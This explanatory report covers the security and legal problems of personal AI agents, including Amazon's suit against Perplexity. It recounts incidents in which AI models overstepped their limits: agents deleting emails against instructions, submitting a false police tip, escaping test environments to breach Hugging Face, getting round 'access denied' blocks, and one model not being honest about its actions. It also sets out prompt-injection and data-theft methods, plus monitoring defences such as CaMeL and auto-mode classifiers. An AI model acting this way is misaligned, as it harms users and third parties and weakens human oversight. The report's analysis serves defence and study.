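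Signal had tried this once before, in 2025, when it blocked screenshots on Windows 11 because of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly captured the screen. Signal was already warning in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that agents with wide permissions could break down the separation between apps and operating systems. Blocking screenshots could also interfere with the screen readers and magnifiers that some disabled people rely on, and an app that can't tell a screen reader from an AI agent has to block both or neither.

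Signal therefore asked Apple, Google and Microsoft, which make the operating systems, to give developers an easy way to keep their apps' contents away from AI, bar third-party agents from taking data without consent, and properly document what the built-in agents do. Google and Microsoft declined to comment to Smalley, and Apple did not immediately respond. Signal said it was cautiously optimistic about its private talks with Apple and Google.

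Udbhav Tiwari, who leads Signal's strategy and global affairs, also raised the possibility of government surveillance. An agency that wants someone's encrypted messages now has to break the encryption or put spyware on a phone. If an AI company has already collected the messages, the agency could ask the company for them. How serious this risk is depends on what the assistants send off the device and how long anyone keeps it, and Signal says that information is missing.

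Chinese apps had responded more forcefully a year earlier. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of a phone assistant that could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps. It was built into a phone made by ZTE. Within days users complained that WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, was logging them out. ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and soon restricted it in financial apps too. WeChat could lock out users because few people in China can manage without it, but a small app that did the same might lose them.

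### Open shops and closed ones

Shops and banks have to decide whether to serve customers who use AI agents. Walmart opened its platform to AI shopping agents on October 21, the day Duet launched. Amazon and Bank of America have publicly resisted them, according to Arnold & Porter. The Record reported on November 12 that United Airlines would also block customers from using agents, citing cyber threats.

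Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on September 20, after Meta declined a request to take Amazon out of it. Customers using Muse to shop saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the conditions of use they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's complaints: Meta never told Amazon that Muse would visit, Muse does not identify itself, it appears to store customers' passwords, and it scrapes data from their accounts. Amazon also says that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages, so they may show customers products chosen without regard to their shopping history.

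Amazon objects to Meta storing Amazon customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse can't see them, because they are stored where the model can't read them. That might satisfy a customer, but Amazon would still have no way of checking how well Meta protects the passwords.

Amazon's complaint about personalisation is harder to take at face value, because it also uses those pages to sell things. In an earlier dispute, the AI company Perplexity said that Amazon's real objection was to losing an audience for its advertising, since agents don't see the ads. Amazon has a commercial reason to keep people looking at its pages and some real security concerns, and blocking agents addresses both equally well. It does not oppose agents in principle. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that Amazon is talking to other companies about letting their agents shop there.

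Amazon says Muse is like a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits if Muse is a business that stands between Amazon and its customers, but it fits badly if Muse is more like a web browser, because customers use browsers to place their own orders and browser makers don't ask shops for permission. A court has now had to choose between these two views in a case about a different agent.

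Banks have a stronger case because the harm is worse when something goes wrong. A customer can usually return a wrong purchase but may never recover a wrong transfer. Anthropic's refusal to let Duet move money suggests that at least one company making agents sees the risk similarly.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, saying that the agent did this covertly and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. It relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that applies while a case continues. She found that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation, and that its customers' permission was not enough.

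The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. The decision depended on how the Assistant works, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the customer's computer carries out. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity never communicated directly with Amazon's servers.

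The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as meaning a person, and held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". So the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges were uneasy about Amazon's reading of the law because it might expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. One of its examples was that the Assistant might not pick the best price.

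Several civil liberties groups had supported Perplexity's appeal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also backed EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* says that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. Under that reading, a company could have turned many ordinary uses of its website into hacking just by forbidding them.

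The ruling for Perplexity covers only the federal law and its Californian counterpart, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. The protection also depends on the route the data takes, and it is weakest for the most popular design for a personal agent, which uses a browser on the maker's cloud computer. Muse and Duet work this way, so their requests to a website need not pass through the user's machine. Cooley's lawyers warn that agents of this kind carry more legal risk.

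Amazon again asked the appeals court to intervene, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from its own servers contradicted.

The case has since gone somewhat better for Amazon. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since thrown out parts of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead, Eslinger reported on December 1 in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). If the mobile version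 reaches Amazon through Perplexity's servers, the reasoning that won the appeal may not cover it. No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law, and the temporary ban is no longer in force.

### Whose permission counts?

The case for delegation is that people are already allowed to read their own messages and buy their own groceries, so it seems odd that they need a company's consent to have software do it. Perplexity says it is defending people's right to choose whatever AI they want, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The appeals court was sympathetic, writing that a ban would impair consumer choice. There is also a danger that large companies will block other people's agents and then offer their own.

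Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, says that if any website can make access illegal by adding a line to its terms, people might have to check for permission before visiting each site and could break the law by accident. He also recognizes that Amazon had plainly told Perplexity to stay out, and that a company that runs servers needs some power to exclude visitors because some are attackers. He expects companies to claim more of that power than they need.

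He also asks what happens to the customers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon may have claims against them, at least for breaking its terms of service. A retailer is unlikely to sue many of its own shoppers, but it can close their accounts. A company that wins the right to have its agent treated as the user's tool could thus shift legal risk from itself to its users.

Amazon's request that agents identify themselves looks like a reasonable compromise, because a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can ask for an extra confirmation or trace a faulty order. But the shop can also use the label to block the agent, so an agent that identifies itself may get less done than one that passes for a person. Agent makers have little reason to accept labels unless shops promise something in return, such as the kind of access Walmart has offered.

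None of these arguments covers Anya's situation. A shop can refuse an agent and a user can disconnect one, but she can't do either to an agent on the user's side of the conversation, and she may not know it is there. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* argues that this is mainly an old problem of trust, because a friend could always put a screenshot on someone else's server. That is true, but a friend usually picks out one message for a reason. An agent with access to the whole app may process every message anyone sends, including those the user never thought of sharing.

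## What has gone wrong with agents that have this access?

Agents with access to real accounts and websites have deleted their users' email, given out a home address and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Some agents did things nobody had asked for, some acted within permissions their users had misunderstood, and others took orders from a stranger. Fixing one of these causes may not fix another, because an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will still send out an address if its user has clicked the wrong button.

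### An instruction to wait

Summer Yue's job as director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab is to get AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was working on, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

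The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but Yue thought her real inbox was too big for it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The messages filled the context window, and OpenClaw compressed the session to make room. The compressed version probably left out her instruction to wait, which would explain why the agent carried on. Another possible cause is a "be proactive" instruction in the agent's files. Yue had removed all the ones she could find, but said she might have missed something.

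She called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. Her instruction was only text in the context window. A connection that could read mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox even if the agent lost track of that instruction.

Other agents besides OpenClaw have forgotten instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company's own models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, until OpenAI trained them to remember better.

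An agent can also harm someone other than its user. An Australian tech worker asked his OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, according to The Business Times' *The Web isn't ready for millions of rule-bending bots*. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled another person's place.

### Forms sent to governments

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' websites, including some that belonged to federal, state and local government agencies (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Bloomberg). Most of the actions happened during the company's internal tests.

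Several incidents involved web forms, which OpenAI had not let WebGPT or ChatGPT's first browser use. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form when it should have used a practice copy.

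The false murder tip also came from Haiku 4.5, which was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page described no suspect. The testers were partly at fault, because their instructions barred the model from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, the most obvious way to affect a live website.

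In other cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. For example, while working on two tasks unrelated to hacking, Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data that visitors normally have to pay for. One task was to identify where someone had taken a photograph, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, and the other was a statistics problem.

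Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and that Haiku seemed to be producing example text, not trying to deceive anyone. The company notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which described the incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. The Philadelphia police confirmed that their system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. But the tip arrived on July 18 and Anthropic didn't find it until September 28, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

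### OpenAI's internal tests

OpenAI had several incidents in 2026, mostly with models that customers never used. In July it described a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI had not expected from earlier tests, so OpenAI withdrew it, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to OpenAI's internal chat. The public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so the model posted them there. Earlier models had given up when they couldn't reach GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but several outsiders had already used the idea in their own entries.

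The most serious incident also came to light in July. Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and the following week OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the problem. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. In August, OpenAI's investigation found that a research model never meant for release was mainly responsible, and that there had been warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

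Those models were supposed to be hacking something, so the intrusion is a poor guide to how an agent will behave on an everyday task such as booking a table. Anthropic's comparable incidents, disclosed on July 30, also happened in hacking tests. The company and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise.

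GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to personal agents because OpenAI had planned to sell it. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release in September because the model sometimes acted without the user's permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done. In *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and not making it so "lazy" that it quits at the first difficulty. Users want an agent that keeps going when a website malfunctions, but the same persistence can lead it to bypass a deliberate limit.

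OpenAI also apologised that month after its models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and testing. One breach happened in June, but Australia learned of it only in September, through an email to a public mailbox. Chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the company had not disclosed incidents as fast as it would have liked.

### "Allow always"

Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Meta's Muse to help him sell some things on Facebook Marketplace. He then posted that Muse had given someone his home address without permission, for a sale he had never agreed to. The posts spread widely, and David Singleton, a Meta executive, got involved.

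Robb later explained that he had given permission. Muse had drafted a reply for buyers that included the pickup address, and he expected it to check with him before sending the address to anyone. But he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so Muse sent the message to everyone who made an offer, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*.

The software worked as designed. Robb was looking at one message when he clicked, but his click also approved every later message of that kind, including those to people he hadn't yet heard from. Jason Aten, the columnist whose texts Muse had read, made a point that applies to Robb too: a design that surprises people is bad, even if they did click something.

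### A reminder about a sister's message

Muse, running on a Meta employee's own phone, reminded her to answer her sister, who had written to her on Signal. The employee told colleagues that she had "definitely" not given Muse access to other apps. One of them found that Muse's default setup on Android included permission to read notifications, where the message had appeared.

Her post was one of those that led Reuters to test Muse's access to Signal, in an investigation carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, helped with the tests. Only the iPhone blocked Muse's requests. Meta called the cases Reuters found "isolated incidents". Google said that people must deliberately allow access to notifications, which the employee may have done during setup without realising that it included Signal.

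Other posts are harder to interpret. One employee had been getting fishing forecasts from Muse when it also gave him the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. He feared that they belonged to someone else. Meta said many such messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that it had already fixed the problem. Reuters couldn't determine whether the balances were real, and the employee couldn't have told from the screen whether they were invented or a stranger's.

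Some mistakes cost money. One employee said Meta's Muse agent had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another tester said it had signed up his dog for insurance at $888 a month, when he had been paying $200. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, includes that case and Meta's reply that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public. The public versions may not have some of these faults, though Meta didn't say which.

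### Agents of Chaos

Most of these agents were working for one person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when other people can also talk to an agent. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave.

Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with file storage, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and a memory that lasted between sessions. It could run any shell command and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the attacks came from people other than the agent's owner.

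The researchers describe eleven representative cases, along with some attacks that failed. In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. The researcher kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice, and Ash wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the online mailbox, where Ash's owner could see it, and he had to set up the agent's email again by hand.

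An impostor did more damage by changing their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash refused the impostor's first orders because the account's permanent ID number didn't match the owner's. The impostor then opened a new private chat, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and checked only the name. Ash deleted the files containing its memory and instructions, and accepted the impostor as its administrator.

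These are some of the other cases:

| What a researcher did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent emails | The agent supplied 124 records, then the full text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher |
| Asked for a Social Security number from the owner's email, then for the whole email | The agent refused to give the number, but sent the email with the number, bank details and medical details in it |
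| Told two agents to keep replying to each other | They did so for about an hour, and one set up a background job with no end date |
| Sent more than ten emails with large attachments | The mail server stopped working after the tenth |
| Asked about the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai | The answer broke off with "unknown error", which the researchers blame on the model's provider |
| Complained about a breach of privacy and rejected every remedy | The agent removed names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, until its owner told it to stay |

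(The owner with the Social Security number was fictional, and the researchers had planted his details.)

The agents also acted less independently than their access allowed. They could schedule their own work but rarely did, and they usually asked people for detailed instructions. Getting one agent to check email and respond when appropriate took several days, because it kept replying to messages it had already answered.

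### Existence, not frequency

An exploratory study like this can show that a failure is possible, such as an agent handing over a Social Security number. Shapira and colleagues say this was their purpose and that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. The study has no count of attempts from which to calculate a rate, and twenty people looking for weaknesses will find more of them than twenty people using an agent to plan their week.

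It also has no control group, so it can't show what caused the failures. It might have tested the same agents without lasting memory or with a restricted shell, or given a human assistant the same requests. Some human assistants would probably have forwarded the email too. The models can't be compared either. Six of the first eight cases involved only agents using Kimi K2.5, but there were twice as many of those agents, and nobody spread the attacks evenly.

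The setup was also unusually permissive. The researchers deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for several users and that strangers shouldn't be able to reach them through channels such as Discord. Someone who follows that advice would avoid the impostor's private chat but would still be exposed to some of the other attacks, because anyone who knows an agent's email address can write to it.

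### How common are such failures?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often personal agents cause harm in ordinary use. The known cases come from people who noticed a problem and reported it, and from companies that searched their own records.

It is hard to tell how often Muse takes unwanted actions. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about such actions, and people have downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. Dividing the first number by the second would give a low but meaningless failure rate, because the posts came only from Meta employees, who use different versions, and the number of employees using Muse isn't public. Public incident lists also lack the totals needed to calculate a rate. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on Yue's inbox, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw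 AI Agent* (2026). It records the failure, but not how many other inboxes OpenClaw tidied without trouble.

Anthropic has published incident counts from the largest samples. For its July disclosure, it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which a model reached the open internet and attacked real systems. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the rate reflects how often that partner's test environments were misconfigured more than how often Claude oversteps. It also leaves out lesser problems, such as the forms Anthropic disclosed in October.

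Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found that it got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or individual outputs, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's safety document. The risk per job is higher because an agent may produce hundreds of outputs in a single job. If the rate stayed the same throughout, up to 2.5% of 250-step tasks would include a circumvention (250 × 0.01%). Many of those would do no harm. The 0.01% figure excludes mistakes that break no restriction, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

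The closest thing to an error rate for everyday errands is still OpenAI's early test of Operator, in which the model made 13 harmful or annoying mistakes in 100 requests. That result dates from January 2025, before OpenAI added confirmations, so it is probably too high for current products.

Even a company that wanted to publish a rate would have to decide what to count. OpenAI says there is no clear industry standard for reporting unexpected AI behaviour, particularly when it falls short of a conventional security breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Counts based on complaints can be too high or too low. Robb's first post would have been counted as a case of an agent acting without permission, though that account turned out to be wrong. The false murder tip would have been missing from the count for the two months it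 went unreported.

News coverage can't show how often agents fail, because a popular product will generate bad stories even if failures are rare. Meta says about a quarter of Muse account holders use it each day. With 10 million accounts, one serious mistake a day for every 100,000 daily users would mean about 25 serious mistakes a day.

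## Which limits have replaced the old ones, and do they work?

Companies used to keep chatbots safe mainly by withholding powers, but they now grant most of those powers under conditions. ChatGPT's first browser could not submit forms, while a current agent can fill in a form but usually has to ask the user before submitting anything important. A condition restricts the user less than a ban does, but it has to work every time the agent acts, whereas nobody can misuse a power that the harness doesn't offer.

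### Six conditions on one mailbox

Suppose the user who met Anya for coffee now wants an assistant to look after a whole mailbox. The developer could impose any of these conditions:

| Condition | In the mailbox | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The assistant can search and read, but not send or delete. | It may leak what it reads through another tool, such as a browser. |
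| Narrow permissions | It can open one folder, or write drafts but not send them. | The folder may contain something the user forgot about. |
| Approval | It asks before sending or deleting. | The user may click "yes" without reading. |
| Required attention | It pauses when the user looks away. | The user saves little time, and may watch without noticing a mistake. |
| Isolated machine | It works on a computer with none of the user's files. | It can still misuse any account it has signed in to. |
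| Automated check | Another program judges each action first. | The program may misjudge. |

Software outside the model enforces the first two, so they hold even when an attacker fully controls what the model writes. Approval depends on a person paying attention, and an automated check usually depends on another model's judgement.

Narrow permissions work only if someone chooses them well, and agents now make some of those choices. At Anthropic, Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records but picked a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

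### The lethal trifecta

Whether a permission is safe also depends on what else the agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out.

An email assistant normally has all three powers. In an example adapted from Willison, a stranger writes to the mailbox claiming that the user wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The assistant reads the message, finds the emails and forwards them. It needs no special access, because its job already includes reading, searching and sending email. Removing any one of the three powers prevents the theft, but some removals make the assistant much less useful than others.

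The user could keep private data away from the assistant by giving it a separate email address for newsletters and restaurant bookings. The stranger's message might still arrive, but the assistant would have no password resets to forward. It also couldn't look up what Anya wrote last month or when the car insurance runs out.

Shutting out untrusted content would restrict the assistant much more, since almost everything in an inbox comes from other people. Even a message from Anya's address could come from someone who has broken into her account. An assistant that could read only the user's own notes and sent mail could write new messages but couldn't reply to incoming ones.

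If the assistant had no way to send data out, it might still obey the stranger and collect the password resets, but it couldn't pass them on. The user would have to send every reply, and the assistant couldn't browse the web freely to check train times, because a web address can carry stolen text. Willison thinks the power to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system far less useful.

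Developers often overlook a way for data to leak, though. Willison's posts tagged *lethal-trifecta* describe a flaw that Ayush Paul found in Claude's web tool in 2026. To prevent leaks, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or linked from a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructed Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The attack revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

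Two other attacks used routes that looked harmless. Claude Cowork could send data only to approved sites, but one of those was Anthropic's own service. Researchers at PromptArmor got Cowork to upload a user's files there with an attacker's account key. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and when the user opened such an email, an image in it could send data to an attacker.

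In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a setting called Lockdown Mode, which restricts network requests that could carry data out. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison approves of the setting because it controls what data may leave through fixed rules, which an attacker can't override by persuasion. But he also sees it as a sign that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommends Lockdown Mode for people at higher risk and acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful.

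Willison distrusts products that promise to filter out "95% of attacks", because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 15 times would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

### Separating instructions from data

Attackers will sometimes trick a model, and CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, limits what they gain when they do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the design. CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

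Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Anya the document she requested in her last email. The first model sees this request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds Anya's last email, extracts the document's name, fetches the document, and sends it to her. The second model reads the email and extracts the name, but it can't use any tools. An instruction hidden in the email therefore can't add a step to the program. At worst, it changes the name that the second model extracts.

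That could still do damage if the new name were "passwords". So the interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a security policy before running a tool. If the user has never shared the password file with Anya, the policy can block the email or require approval.

On AgentDojo, a test with simulated email, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The overall loss is modest, but it isn't spread evenly. CaMeL does poorly when the plan itself depends on untrusted text, as in "do whatever Anya's email asks", and people delegate many jobs that way. Someone also has to write the security policies. If they are too strict, the user gets constant approval requests, and if they are too loose, the guarantee covers very little. CaMeL also doesn't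 stop a dishonest email from producing a misleading summary.

### Do people read what they approve?

Requiring a user's approval can fail because the agent doesn't ask or because the user doesn't check what they are approving. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it measured only how often the agent asked. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, though OpenAI believed the true rate was higher because the test had flaws. It asked in 99.9% to 100% of cases before three critical kinds of action, which were changing who can open a document, sending a high-stakes message, and completing a financial transaction. It was less reliable at refusing tasks it was supposed to turn down, such as bank transfers, which it refused in 89% of tests.

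Users are the weaker part of the arrangement. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when the question seems worth their time.

To test whether people pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

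If an agent asked for approval 91% of the time and its user refused 13.6% of dangerous requests, approval would stop about one dangerous action in eight. The two figures come from different products, so this is only an illustration. People may also be more careful with their own email than paid testers were with someone else's code. Still, approval prompts become less effective the more often they appear, so they are badly suited to an agent that works all day.

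Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Privacy International objects that AI companies sell agents as a way to save effort, then make users responsible for monitoring them.

### A second model in place of the user

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automatic check, called auto mode, for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

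Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a Claude model, that judges an agent's riskier actions before they run. The harness lets harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without this check. The classifier sees what the user has written and which actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for an exception, and instructions hidden on a web page never reach the classifier.

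The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reconsiders the blocked actions more carefully. On 10,000 real actions at Anthropic, this second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

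An early version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "tidy up my inbox" as permission to delete old messages permanently.

Anthropic tested auto mode on the dangerous commands from the study of testers, and auto mode blocked 89.0% of them. It blocked 800 that a person had approved and let through six that a person had stopped. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

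Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a model. All these figures come from coding, where a program can often detect that a command will erase a database, but it may be unable to detect that an email is going to the wrong person.

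### How often do hidden instructions succeed?

Models have become much harder to trick, although the results depend heavily on the test. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Attackers who could make 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards.

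Anthropic and OpenAI have since published results from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, which count an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts works. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.0% of attacks succeeded, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports success rates of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare coding agents in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

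| Model | Test conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's test; web pages try to make the agent fetch and leak private data; model without other safeguards | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, with safeguards, within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 129 browser scenarios, in Anthropic's own software | 0% |
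| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan, coding, tools and computer use, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Trajectory Labs, in Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, July 2026 | Trajectory Labs, in Claude Code with auto mode | 0% |
| Dots, September 2026 | OpenAI's test; 16,600 malicious emails among 50,000 | 0% |

The test of Dots is the closest to the assistant in the mailbox, and its clean result over 16,600 malicious emails is impressive. But OpenAI generated those emails with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, which it also uses to train its models to resist attacks. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, may have learned to resist GPT-Red better than it resists other attackers. Some attacks on the same model succeeded in the Gray Swan test, which OpenAI didn't write. Human testers also found weaknesses in Dots. OpenAI fixed some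 and launched the product with others still open, reasoning that most attacks needed elaborate preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

In the Trajectory Labs test, auto mode had few attacks left to stop because the Claude models resisted nearly all of them on their own. With all permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. The test also used attacks prepared in advance against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who can study the current model and adjust will probably succeed more often.

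Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he describes an attack that he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a command before testing, and that command downloads a second package that steals data. The command looks ordinary because programmers run similar ones all the time.

### Stopping at an obstacle

Many of the failures in the last section involved no attacker. The agent met an obstacle and found a way round it. OpenAI tested for this in simulated workplaces, starting each run just after the model had hit a restriction, such as an "access denied" message. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. When an automatic reviewer had explicitly refused an action and told the models not to try anything similar, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to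 get round the refusal in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

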